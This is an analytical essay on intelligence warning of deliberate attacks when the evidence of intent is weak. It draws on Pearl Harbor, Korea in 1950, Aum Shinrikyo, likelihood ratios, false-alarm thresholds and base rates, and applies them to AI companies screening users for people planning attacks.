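# Warning of intentional AI-enabled attacks when evidence of intent is weak

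## What is attack warning, and what makes a sign of intent soft?

Attack warning is intelligence work that tries to tell decision-makers, early enough for them to respond, that someone is preparing to do deliberate harm. It became a specialty in the early Cold War, when American officials with fresh memories of Pearl Harbor feared another attack without a declaration of war. Much of its vocabulary comes from Grabo, a practitioner who condensed about twenty-five years of work on American warning problems into *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook that first circulated in classified form in the 1970s. Grabo describes a warning as a hypothesis about what an adversary is probably planning or doing, which nobody can prove or disprove until it is too late to act on it.

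Two newer problems, AI-enabled attacks and AI crash programs, call for the same kind of judgment. In an AI-enabled attack, a person or group uses an AI system to plan or carry out serious harm. For example, an extremist might get a chatbot's help to break into the software that runs a city's water supply. A crash program is a state's concentrated and usually secret effort to gain a decisive capability quickly. The Soviet atomic bomb is the familiar case. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*). In an AI crash program, a government would quietly gather chips, electricity and researchers to build a system its rivals could not match in time.

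An attacker, unlike a failing dam or reactor, tries to hide the warning signs. Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises, and Langan Riekhof and Lin call such deception the easiest way to achieve surprise. An attacker can also change its mind. According to Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, a declassified article on the timing of attacks, Hitler postponed the 1940 offensive in western Europe 29 times, many of them at the last minute. And an attacker can react to being watched. Commanders have moved the date of an operation just because they suspected that the enemy had learned it. A warning may therefore be right when an analyst issues it and wrong the next day, partly because of what the defender did in response.

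### Indicators, indications and timing

Warning analysts begin by listing indicators, the steps that an adversary would probably take when preparing an attack, so that they know in advance what to watch for. An indication is information that one of these steps may actually be happening. Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* describes the 123-entry list that the American National Indications Center kept on the Soviet bloc and China. One entry was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels, and a Soviet Tu-95's flight over the American carrier *Constellation* provided an indication of it.

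Grabo counts almost anything as an indication, including a photograph, a diplomatic note or the absence of something, if it seems to give some insight into what the enemy will do. An AI company could keep a similar list of indicators. "User asks how to get around a supplier's background check" would be an indicator, and a specific account asking that question would be an indication. Using separate words helps analysts avoid confusing what they expected with what they saw.

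Strategic warning is a judgment, made weeks or months ahead, that an attack is likely. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is imminent or already under way, typically from radar or troops at the front. A defender can have strategic warning without tactical warning. From December 1944 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East, and by July 1945 they had correctly concluded that the Soviets would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and the Japanese army in Manchuria had no immediate notice of it.

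Grabo argued that signs of a coming attack often become scarcer as the attack approaches. Armies complete most of the large, visible preparations, such as moving divisions and stockpiling fuel and ammunition, weeks or months ahead. The last steps, such as holding staff conferences, issuing ammunition to units and giving the final order, are small and easy to conceal. An analyst who watches only the newest reports will see a lull and may conclude that the danger has eased.

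Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the main deployments were largely complete by 1 August, and American intelligence was then most confident that the Soviets were ready to invade. Moscow instead reached a shaky political agreement with Prague. American analysts began to play down the threat almost at once, although Soviet divisions were still moving into Poland and supply activity stayed high. The invasion came on the night of 20 August. Grabo complained that analysts already had excellent strategic evidence but held back their judgment while they waited for something more specific.

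Waiting to learn the date of an attack is a poor basis for warning, because attacks are often postponed. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a set day of attack, in which about 44 percent started late, usually because of weather or administrative problems, 5 percent started early, and only 51 percent kept to schedule. Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, gave the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler fixed for attacking them, and Hitler cancelled one after another. When Oster passed on the true date a week in advance, the Dutch did not put their forces on alert. Grabo therefore concluded that, of the judgments analysts can make, they are most likely to be right about whether an enemy is preparing to attack and least likely to be right about when it will strike.

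The argument about timing also applies to AI, at least in outline. A person who has already got the technical help they wanted from a chatbot has no reason to keep asking, so no one should be reassured when a suspicious account stops sending requests.

### Soft signs and hard signs

An analyst with an indication in hand still has to decide how much it is worth. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an early attempt to bring probability into CIA analysis, observed that evidence seldom settles a case and usually just moves one hypothesis up or down the scale. A companion piece, *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, treats strategic warning as a contest between two hypotheses, "imminent attack" and "no imminent attack", and asks how far each piece of evidence shifts the odds between them. The measure of that shift is the likelihood ratio:

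likelihood ratio = P(sign, if an attack is in preparation) ÷ P(sign, if no attack is in preparation)

Here P stands for probability. Bayes' theorem then gives the update:

odds of attack after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless because it appears as often in peace as before an attack. A soft indicator has a ratio not far above 1 because it fits an attack but also has common innocent explanations. A hard indicator has a high ratio because the step is burdensome and people seldom take it unless they are preparing to attack.

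The burning of diplomatic codes is a hard sign. An embassy that destroys its codes and confidential papers can no longer communicate normally with its capital, so governments do not give the order lightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government on the edge of war gives the order 80 percent of the time, and a government in an equally tense week that ends peacefully gives it 2 percent of the time. The order is then 40 times as likely when war is coming. An analyst who put the odds of war at 1 to 20 (a little under 5 percent) before learning of the burning should raise them to 2 to 1 in favor (about 67 percent). Setting the starting odds is the problem of base rates, which matters a great deal when attackers are rare.

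A military exercise is a soft sign of intent, and Egypt deliberately made one softer. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes how the Egyptian army held a yearly exercise beside the Suez Canal from the late 1960s, until Israeli intelligence came to expect a surge of troops there. In October 1973 the exercise was cover for a real attack. An army will hold its annual exercise whether or not it plans to use it as cover for an attack, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio might have been 5 or 10 the first time the troops massed, but it fell with each year that passed without an attack.

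The softness of a sign therefore depends on who else does the same thing, and an adversary can soften a sign by repeating the act when it plans no attack. Hard signs resist this because they require a real sacrifice, and few governments could burn their codes every autumn for show. Most of the signs available to an AI company take little effort to produce, whatever the person's intent. A question about how a virus spreads through the air might come from a poisoner, but nursing students, novelists and worried parents ask it too.

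The ratio also depends on which attack the analyst has in mind. Ramsey and Boerner asked five experienced people to score 28 of the 123 indicators against seven hypotheses, among them surprise attack, limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The scores ran from −2 (strong evidence against) to +2 (strong evidence for). Ramsey and Boerner regarded expanded submarine patrols as a relatively unambiguous step toward general war. The widespread appearance of new ciphers might be protective preparation for a surprise attack, but by itself it could have several other explanations. On some indicators the five scorers agreed little or not at all, partly because they had interpreted the terms defining the hypotheses differently.

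Those scores were expert opinion, as is nearly every likelihood ratio in this field, because there have been too few surprise attacks to count how often each sign came before one. The arithmetic is still useful because it requires analysts to estimate the denominator (how common the sign is when nothing is wrong), which people tend to skip.

Soft signs add up when they are independent. Five independent signs with a ratio of 2 each multiply to 32, nearly as strong as the code burning. If all five have a single innocent cause, such as a user who is writing a thriller, the other four add almost nothing to the first. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) builds a formal model of the warning decision and identifies this dependence between signals as one of the main sources of mathematical difficulty.

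### From sign to decision: Pearl Harbor

A correct reading of the evidence protects people only if someone acts on it. Copple describes four steps identified by the strategist Thomas Mahnken. First, intelligence collectors observe the enemy's action or miss it. Second, analysts interpret what was collected, rightly or wrongly. Third, they present their interpretation to decision-makers. Fourth, the decision-makers take the right action, the wrong one or none. According to *Constructing Cassandra*, a review in a CIA journal, the former naval intelligence officer Erik Dahl uses nearly the same steps but ends with whether the policymaker is willing to accept the intelligence.

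Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 strained every stage of the warning process. A joint committee of Congress investigated the attack, and *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), by the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, sorted the committee's findings by collection, evaluation and dissemination.

Collection was the strongest link. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, under the cover name Magic, and the committee gave the codebreakers its highest commendation. But several significant intercepts were still untranslated on the day of the attack, including Tokyo's first question about certain defenses of the fleet in Pearl Harbor. The Navy had also lost track of four Japanese carriers.

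Interpretation went worse. On 15 November, Tokyo told its Honolulu consulate to report the ships in harbor at least twice a week and to take extra care over secrecy. The Americans translated the message on 3 December, but no senior officer in Washington saw much significance in it. The message looks glaring in hindsight, but its likelihood ratio was modest at the time, because Japan was also gathering intelligence on naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila, and its officials were known for collecting every detail. After the war, Japanese officials who listed the information behind the attack did not include the harbor reports.

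The missing carriers were a harder case. On 1 December Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, learned that the Japanese navy had changed its radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day the fleet's intelligence officer told him that there was no reliable information on the carriers, and Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell reran the crisis through their model and concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence had carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. They built the model knowing the outcome, but the committee had reached a similar view of the radio evidence in 1946.

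The committee held that Kimmel and General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, had enough information to make a correct estimate. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, reconstructed the intelligence picture as the participants saw it before the attack and judged them less harshly. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the pieces of information that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of material that pointed elsewhere. Many of the reports of late 1941 were sensible but pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The signals were mixed in with these reports and scattered across several agencies. Some were delayed by bureaucracy and others were kept back for secrecy, and nobody at the center put them together.

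Wohlstetter has the stronger argument about the place of attack. Even the code burning, the hardest sign of all, gave little indication of where the attack would come. Tokyo would have ordered it whether the first target was Hawaii or Malaya, so its ratio for that question was close to 1. The committee's case is much stronger on whether war was near, and the third link supports it.

Explicit communication is one of seven principles of warning that Proctor (2024) drew from the literature and from practitioners. It was missing in Hawaii, where Kimmel received word four times between 3 and 6 December that Japanese diplomats were destroying codes and papers, but did not tell Short. Kimmel later said the news had not seemed vitally important. Short said nothing else would have affected him more, although some evidence suggests the news reached him by another route. In Washington, two admirals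 thought Kimmel was receiving the Magic intercepts directly, and neither checked in more than six months. On the last morning, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, tried to warn the Pacific outposts after reading an intercept that pointed to some Japanese move at 1 p.m. The Army could not reach Hawaii by radio, and the officer responsible did not tell Marshall.

A warning must also lead to action. Washington had sent both commanders a war warning on 27 November, but Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army would put its radar, guns and fighters on alert. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, saw a general weakness here. He wrote that people hold back until they feel certain that the moment to act has come, and by then they have generally missed it (passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas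 Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

Near-certain evidence of an attack did arrive that morning. A destroyer and a patrol plane sank a small submarine off the harbor between 6:33 and 6:45, and the report reached the naval watch officer at 7:12, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, a summary of official findings. From 7:02, two Army radar operators were plotting aircraft approaching the island. Their control officer took the planes for American B-17s, and the bombing began by 7:55, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. If the officer had believed the operators at about 7:20, the defenders would have had roughly 35 minutes, perhaps enough to man the guns, but the Army's aircraft were on four hours' notice to fly.

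## Should warning rest on what an adversary can do or on what it intends?

Kimmel and Short prepared for the attacks they thought Japan was likely to make, but Japan made a different one. Under an old military rule meant to prevent that mistake, intelligence officers should report what an enemy can do and not what it intends. The rule favors capability-based warning, which draws on what an actor can do regardless of what it intends, and rejects intention-based warning, which draws on evidence of what an actor wants or has decided to do.

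The rule comes from the needs of a commander in the field. A general with an enemy division across the river can count its guns and boats, and can prepare for a crossing whether or not the enemy has planned one. Preparing for a crossing that never comes wastes some labor and sleep, but wrongly assuming that the enemy will stay put could lose the army. Grabo accepted this reasoning for the battlefield, and thought that armies had lost battles and probably wars by ignoring it. She objected to extending it to the intelligence that governments use.

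One objection to basing warning on capabilities was that presidents, legislators and the public want to know what is going to happen. After a surprise, they complain that nobody told them the attack was coming, and seldom that the intelligence services misjudged the enemy's strength. Replying that a report had mentioned the capability does not help much. Grabo added that intelligence services judge intentions all the time without admitting it. An agency that publishes nothing for months about a Chinese attack on the islands off Taiwan has in effect judged that China does not intend one. Analysts tend to say that intentions are unknowable only when the situation changes and the comfortable judgment no longer holds.

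She also disputed the idea that capabilities are easy to measure. Intelligence services usually underestimate the forces in a military buildup, especially on the ground. They did so before North Korea's attack in June 1950 and during North Vietnam's mobilization in 1965–66. Supplies are even harder to estimate, and analysts often assume that the ammunition and fuel have moved forward with the troops. In October 1962 American officials thought there were nuclear weapons in Cuba but could not be sure. Estimates can also be too high, as when the United States considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force in the "missile gap" of the 1950s.

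Intentions are sometimes easier to judge than capabilities. During the Vietnam War, American analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to keep supplying its troops in the south through Laos, but struggled to estimate how much was getting through. Grabo liked to ask skeptics to imagine themselves in the German high command in the spring of 1944, looking across the Channel at the Allied armies in Britain. Nobody there could sensibly have said that the Allies had an enormous capability but that their intention was unknowable.

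She thought analysts should establish the capability first and then judge intentions in light of it. States do not ordinarily pay for a huge and sudden concentration of force unless they expect to use it, so the buildup, a hard indicator in the terms of the last section, is often the best single indication of intent. This largely resolves the dispute for large armies, but only when the preparations are expensive, visible and unusual.

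### Singer's formula

Many analysts learned to combine the two factors by multiplying them. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the habit to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, which contains this expression:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was writing about disarmament. If either factor fell to zero, the perceived threat would vanish, and he proposed to reduce capability by placing weapons in the custody of the United Nations. The idea was older. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on how intelligence agencies assess threats, found the same two factors in British and American assessments from the late 1940s and in a military textbook from 1936. Analysts used the formula to organize their thoughts, and in Vandepeer's view they seldom examined it. He does not suggest that they actually multiplied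 the two factors.

The formula works well when either capability or intent is zero. As the intelligence scholar Richard Betts, whom Vandepeer quotes, put it, "if either one is zero, the threat is zero." Britain does not worry about French nuclear missiles, because France does not intend to use them against it. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat went away because the fall of the Soviet Union ended the intent, while the estimated capability remained.

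In real cases, intent and capability are seldom zero, and a very small value for one of them can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wanting to attack but could kill 50,000 people, while a second has an even chance of wanting to attack but could kill only 20. If capability is measured by the number of deaths an attack would cause, multiplying it by the chance of intent gives 50 expected deaths for the first group and 10 for the second. The first group is therefore the larger threat even though it almost certainly means no harm, but most people would assign their best investigators to the second.

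The formula is harder to use when one factor is unknown. If the first group's chance of wanting to attack might be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the product runs from 50 to 5,000, and studying its weapons more precisely will not narrow that range. Analysts under pressure are then tempted to treat a lack of evidence of intent as evidence that there is none, and the formula does not prevent them from entering the unknown probability as zero.

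The two factors also depend on each other, because people who want to attack go looking for the means. Multiplication is still correct if the second term takes this into account:

P(able and willing) = P(willing) × P(able, if willing)

The error comes from using the general level of ability in place of the last term. If 10 of 1,000 groups want to carry out a chemical attack and 10 are able to, multiplying 1 percent by 1 percent gives an expected 0.1 groups that are both willing and able. But if the 10 willing groups have spent years hiring chemists and buying equipment, perhaps 5 of them are among the 10 able groups, and the simple product is too low by a factor of 50.

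Capability can also shape intent. A government that finds itself stronger than its neighbor may take up aims it had thought hopeless. The defender's behavior can change an adversary's intent too, as it did China's in 1950. So a warning analyst can use the formula as a reminder to look for both factors, but should not score them separately and multiply the scores.

### How leaders and agencies read intentions

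Political scientist Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) studies how governments have judged adversaries' intentions, drawing on interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 archival documents. It covers British views of Nazi Germany in 1934–39, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency (1977–80) and Ronald Reagan's second term (1985–88). For each case, Yarhi-Milo examined the evidence people cited when they called the adversary expansionist, opportunistic or satisfied with the status quo, and what had happened when they changed their minds.

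One existing theory predicted that observers would judge an adversary's intentions by its military strength, since a country that arms heavily probably has a use for the arms. Another predicted that they would look at actions that involved sacrifice or risk, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty, and ignore mere talk. Yarhi-Milo proposed instead that the evidence people notice depends on who they are. Political leaders would favor vivid information, particularly their own impressions of foreign leaders, and information that fit their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies would favor the subject they knew best, which was usually the adversary's weapons.

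The Carter administration illustrates the split. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although the Soviet buildup would have strengthened his hawkish argument. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter concluded that it was expansionist. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they had an understanding, and he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, thought the invasion was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. The two men disagreed about Soviet intentions even after an invasion, which is about as strong a signal as a state can send.

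The intelligence agencies drew their conclusions about Soviet aims from the military balance. They disagreed about those aims, but the agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected Soviet policy to be more aggressive.

Under Reagan, the two kinds of evidence supported opposite conclusions. Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to like and trust him. In the spring of 1988, after Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections at home, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, decided that Soviet intentions had changed. The intelligence agencies kept treating Gorbachev's concessions as tactics in their joint estimates until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, who had been Reagan's secretary of defense, never changed his mind about Soviet intentions.

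In the British case, Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and got the impression that he would keep his word. Six months later German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. The British Chiefs of Staff had been measuring German rearmament instead. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939.

Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish who was right, but a rough judgment is possible in hindsight. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain and served Reagan fairly well. Counting weapons made the American agencies slow to see that the Cold War was ending and led the British chiefs to a date more than two years too late. Neither kind of evidence justifies much confidence by itself. The American analysts also reasoned in a circle. They assumed something about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces,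 then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections. An analyst who does this may think that capability and intent have confirmed each other, when both conclusions depend on the same assumption.

These findings apply imperfectly to attack warning. Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of long-term political aims, which are vaguer than a plan to attack on a certain day. The British evidence on agencies is also thinner than the American, because the Foreign Office, not the Chiefs of Staff, was responsible for political intelligence. Still, Yarhi-Milo found no sign that American leaders in either Cold War case used the agencies' joint estimates to judge Soviet intentions. A warning based on weapons counts may fail to persuade a president who has met the other side's leader and formed an opinion of him.

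### Korea, 1950

The Chinese intervention in Korea is the standard example of a belief about intentions overriding a visible capability. By the autumn of 1950, American and allied forces under General Douglas MacArthur had driven back the North Korean invasion and were preparing to pursue the enemy north. On 3 October, Chinese officials summoned the Indian ambassador in Beijing and told him China would enter the war if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas. The forces crossed it, and when President Harry Truman met MacArthur on Wake Island on 15 October, both men arrived with assessments that Chinese intervention was unlikely.

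Chinese troops appeared in Korea about eleven days later. Allied soldiers fought them, took prisoners and identified their units. Intelligence reports described a large buildup across the border in Manchuria and preparations for war throughout China. In early November, Chinese and international communist propaganda swung sharply to all-out support for North Korea. On 15 November, the interagency committee responsible for judging enemy intentions reached a conclusion that Grabo considered a substantial warning of major intervention, though not as loud or clear as it could have been.

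No one ordered a halt, and MacArthur's forces kept advancing toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. They made no defensive preparations in case China launched a major attack. China launched its main offensive on 26 November and nearly inflicted a military disaster.

Grabo blamed the failure on neglect of the commander's rule. The Chinese were able to intervene, and a cautious commander would have prepared for that without first deciding whether they wanted to. She is surely right, because the rule would have worked in Korea even with the low estimates of the time. Chinese deployments to Manchuria were probably at least double most estimates, but the numbers that Washington and MacArthur's headquarters accepted were large enough to justify defensive positions.

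But Korea is a weak argument for ignoring intentions, because the evidence of intent was good and pointed the same way. Beijing had said what would make it intervene, the allies had done it, and Chinese soldiers had then appeared on the battlefield. The statement of 3 October was easy to make and might have been a bluff, but sending troops was a serious commitment. An earlier belief that China did not mean to fight prevailed over this evidence, and a similar belief about Egypt misled Israeli analysts in 1973.

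The failure is also hard to blame on collection. Grabo observed in the 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* that studies of warning failures often find that inadequate analysis, more than a shortage of information, was the main cause. In Korea, even the analysis was adequate by mid-November. Nobody has been able to establish who read the committee's judgment or how many readers believed it. Grabo thought one staff officer could have changed the outcome by convincing MacArthur in time.

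### Aum Shinrikyo, 1995

Armies are large enough that somebody usually sees them move. In the same monograph, Grabo called terrorism possibly the hardest warning problem. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows why, although it was quite visible. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Japanese police had reasons to suspect the sect of violence more than five years before the subway attack. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for families with relatives in Aum, disappeared with his wife and infant son. There was an Aum badge in their apartment. The police treated the family as missing and learned only after the subway attack that Aum members had murdered all three. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached about a coming Armageddon and mentioned sarin in his sermons.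 Apocalyptic preaching alone is a soft indicator because many harmless groups do it, but his references to a nerve agent were more unusual.

Evidence of capability came in the summer of 1994. On 27 June someone released sarin in a residential district of the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people within days. Three judges who were hearing a land case against Aum lived in the neighborhood. The police at first focused on a local man who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the injured. In July, villagers near Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, below Mount Fuji, complained of foul fumes. Soil from the area contained a residue that sarin leaves as it breaks down. Because almost nothing else leaves this residue, it was a hard indicator, and the police had the result by November, four months before the subway attack.

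Missing information had little to do with why the police did not raid the compound that winter. Separate prefectural forces were responsible for different parts of the case: Kanagawa for the missing lawyer, Nagano for the Matsumoto attack and Yamanashi for the compound. Aum was a registered religious corporation, and Japanese officials were wary of repeating the prewar state's persecution of religious groups. Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan until parliament banned it in April 1995. The police also had to expect that people with a nerve agent might use it on officers raiding the compound.

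On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the sarin residue, and Aum hurriedly destroyed most of its stock and disguised its plant. At the end of February its members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, which gave the capital's large police force a case of its own. The police planned raids for 22 March. Aum learned of the plan, and Asahara ordered the subway attack to try to disrupt them. The police had finally decided to act on the warning, and their decision helped determine the date of the attack.

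Foreign governments knew much less. In October 1995, staff investigators for a United States Senate subcommittee reported finding no evidence that American agencies had regarded Aum as dangerous before the subway attack, although it had recruited and bought equipment openly in several countries. A wealthy religious sect in a friendly country did not fit any category of enemy those agencies were watching.

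A careful estimate of Aum's capability would also have been difficult. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 case study published by the Center for a New American Security, and concluded that the sect's biological weapons program had failed. Its chemical program was more capable than the subway attack suggested. An outsider would have been alarmed by the chemical plant alone, but might have dismissed the sect as incompetent after seeing only its failed attempts to spread germs.

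The Japanese police had a fair amount of evidence for both factors in Singer's formula, but no single office was putting it together. A force investigating a missing lawyer had little reason to think about nerve agents, and the force with the contaminated soil had a suspicious substance but no victim. Hindsight makes the connections look easier than they were. The case against Aum for mass poisoning was weak before November 1994 and became strong only after the soil result. By then the difficulty was finding a legal basis and a safe way to act.

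### What each approach costs

The commander's rule works because a commander usually faces one enemy, but Vandepeer argues that too many non-state actors are capable of a mass-casualty attack for any single intelligence agency to follow. The problem gets worse as dangerous skills spread. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 adult in 100,000 could make a certain poison, and that a new AI system raises this to 1 in 1,000. In a country of 50 million adults, the number of capable people grows from 500 to 50,000, while the number who want to poison anyone may not have changed. Tests of what an AI model can do may show that this shift has happened, but they cannot identify the users who would take advantage of it.

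Vandepeer discusses an article in which the military writer Bill Flynt concluded that analysts should concentrate on intent once capabilities are widespread. That is right insofar as only intent then separates the attacker from the other 49,999 people who have the same capability. But warning then depends entirely on evidence that is scarce and often late. Carter decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist after its army had entered Afghanistan, and Chamberlain gave up on Hitler after German troops had reached Prague. Small groups can move from decision to attack faster than states, and they have fewer people who might reveal the plan.

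Evidence of intent is also easy to fake. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary outlet, defends the agencies' traditional preference for capabilities on these grounds. It argues that leaders have strong reasons to posture, bluff and deceive, so analysts with limited time have sensibly given more weight to what they can observe. Hitler's assurances to Chamberlain are a well-known example of false reassurance. False threats are also common, and taking every one seriously would use up much of an analyst's time. A chatbot user can fake evidence of harmless intent in a few seconds by claiming to be a toxicologist.

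Grabo treated an extraordinary buildup as evidence of intent, and the same reasoning can apply to small groups. If a sect buys nerve-agent ingredients by the ton, far more than any innocent use would need, the excess suggests intent even if nobody has heard its leader give an order. This is probably the most useful idea in the debate for anyone watching small groups. It works less well for a state's secret weapons program, where the buildup is hidden, and it fails when an attack needs little or no buildup. The four men who attacked London's transport system in July 2005, for example, used home-made bombs, and 56 people died, including the bombers.

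## How many false alarms should a warning system accept?

The London bombers needed so little equipment that anyone trying to stop them had to rely on weak signs. A service with only weak signs can warn often and usually be wrong, or it can wait for stronger evidence and miss some attacks. Each case has one of four outcomes. A warning followed by an attack is a hit, a warning without an attack is a false alarm, and an attack without a warning is a miss. If there is neither a warning nor an attack, the service was correctly silent, which is by far the most common outcome, though hardly anyone counts it.

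American tornado forecasters use the same four categories. They have an advantage over intelligence services because they issue many warnings and can usually find out soon afterwards which were right. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74 percent of the National Weather Service's tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 7 in 10 confirmed tornadoes had a warning.

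The 74 percent is a false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

The share of warnings that are false is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning. When attacks are rare, a system can have a very low false positive rate and still be wrong nearly every time it warns.

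The number of false alarms depends partly on the alarm threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before a service issues a warning or acts on one. As an invented example, suppose a warning office looks back over 1,000 tense weeks, 20 of which ended in an attack. The table shows its record at three thresholds, and at the medium threshold with better evidence, such as reports from a spy in the enemy's headquarters.

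| Alarm threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 200 | 780 |
| Medium | 15 | 5 | 50 | 930 |
| High | 8 | 12 | 5 | 975 |
| Medium, better evidence | 19 | 1 | 28 | 952 |

Raising the threshold from low to high removes 195 false alarms but adds 11 misses, and the office learns nothing new about the enemy. Only the spy reduces both false alarms and misses.

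American tornado forecasters made this kind of trade in the 2010s. Lim and colleagues note that after 2012 the false alarm ratio fell, but forecasters also warned of a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less notice. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, an expert explained that the forecasters' skill had not changed, but they were using a higher threshold for warnings. After a missed attack, demands for more vigilance often push the threshold down, which leads to more false alarms unless sources or analysis also improve.

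### When is a probability high enough to act on?

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of an attack. Let C be the cost of responding when no attack is coming, and L the loss from an attack that a response would have avoided. Responding wastes C if there is no attack, which has a probability of 1 − p. Waiting loses L if there is one. So:

expected cost of responding needlessly = (1 − p) × C

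expected cost of waiting = p × L

Responding is the better choice when the second amount is larger than the first, and rearranging gives the rule:

act if p > C ÷ (C + L)

If the avoidable loss is 9 times the harm from a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1 in 10 chance of an attack. If it is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1 in 100. If the two are equal, the threshold is 1 in 2, so acting only when an attack is more likely than not makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as the avoidable loss.

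L covers only the harm that a response could prevent, minus the cost of the response. Grabo thought that no amount of warning would have changed the military outcome in Czechoslovakia in 1968, because the Soviet forces were too large. L was close to zero for the Czechoslovak army, so even a perfect warning would have had little military value.

Grabo suggested that if American officials in early December 1941 had seen even a 10 percent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, they would probably have dispersed the fleet. Under the rule, a 10 percent chance justified dispersal if the avoidable loss, L, was more than 9 times the harm from a needless dispersal. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans, while a needless dispersal would have used fuel and reduced shore leave and training, so a probability well below 10 percent would have been enough.

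She did not think that warning analysts should therefore always present the worst case, since they would lose their credibility. The rule does not require this, because an analyst can report that an attack is unlikely and a decision-maker who knows the consequences of a mistake can still decide to prepare for the attack. The analyst errs by leaving out a 5 percent possibility because it is improbable, or by calling it probable to get attention.

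A high false alarm ratio is therefore weak evidence that a system is badly run. If 26 percent of tornado warnings are right, taking shelter is worthwhile on average whenever the harm it avoids is more than about 3 times the inconvenience of sheltering. The harm easily exceeds that threshold when it may be death. But the rule applies to each warning separately, so sheltering may not be worthwhile for the warnings least likely to be right, even if it is for the average warning.

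The harms also tend to fall on different people. If the police search the home of an innocent chatbot user, that person bears most of C, while the people an attack might have killed bear L. The formula adds C and L as if the same person bore both, and whoever chooses their values decides how much an innocent person's privacy is worth.

### A hundred attackers among a billion users

An AI company watching its users faces the base-rate problem in an extreme form. The base rate is the share of all watched people, groups or states that are preparing an attack. Suppose a company has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. An automatic filter catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then read each flagged conversation. They keep 95 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false ones, and their errors are independent of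 the filter's. The figures are invented, and the error rates are optimistic.

| | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share who are planning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Kept by the reviewers | about 94 | about 10,000 | about 0.9 percent |

The filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of a billion people, or about a million, so about 9,999 of every 10,000 flags are wrong. The review raises the share of real cases nearly a hundredfold, but more than 99 percent of the people still under suspicion are innocent.

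Whether the company should act on the remaining cases depends on the action. If the avoidable loss is 999 times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. At 0.9 percent, the company should act, although it would have been wrong to do so on the filter's flag alone. If the loss is only 99 times the harm, perhaps because the action is harsher and does more damage to an innocent person, the threshold rises to 1 percent. The company should then not act, because 0.9 percent is just below the threshold. A referral, which is a company's report of a user to the police or another authority, could be justified or not, depending on this ratio.

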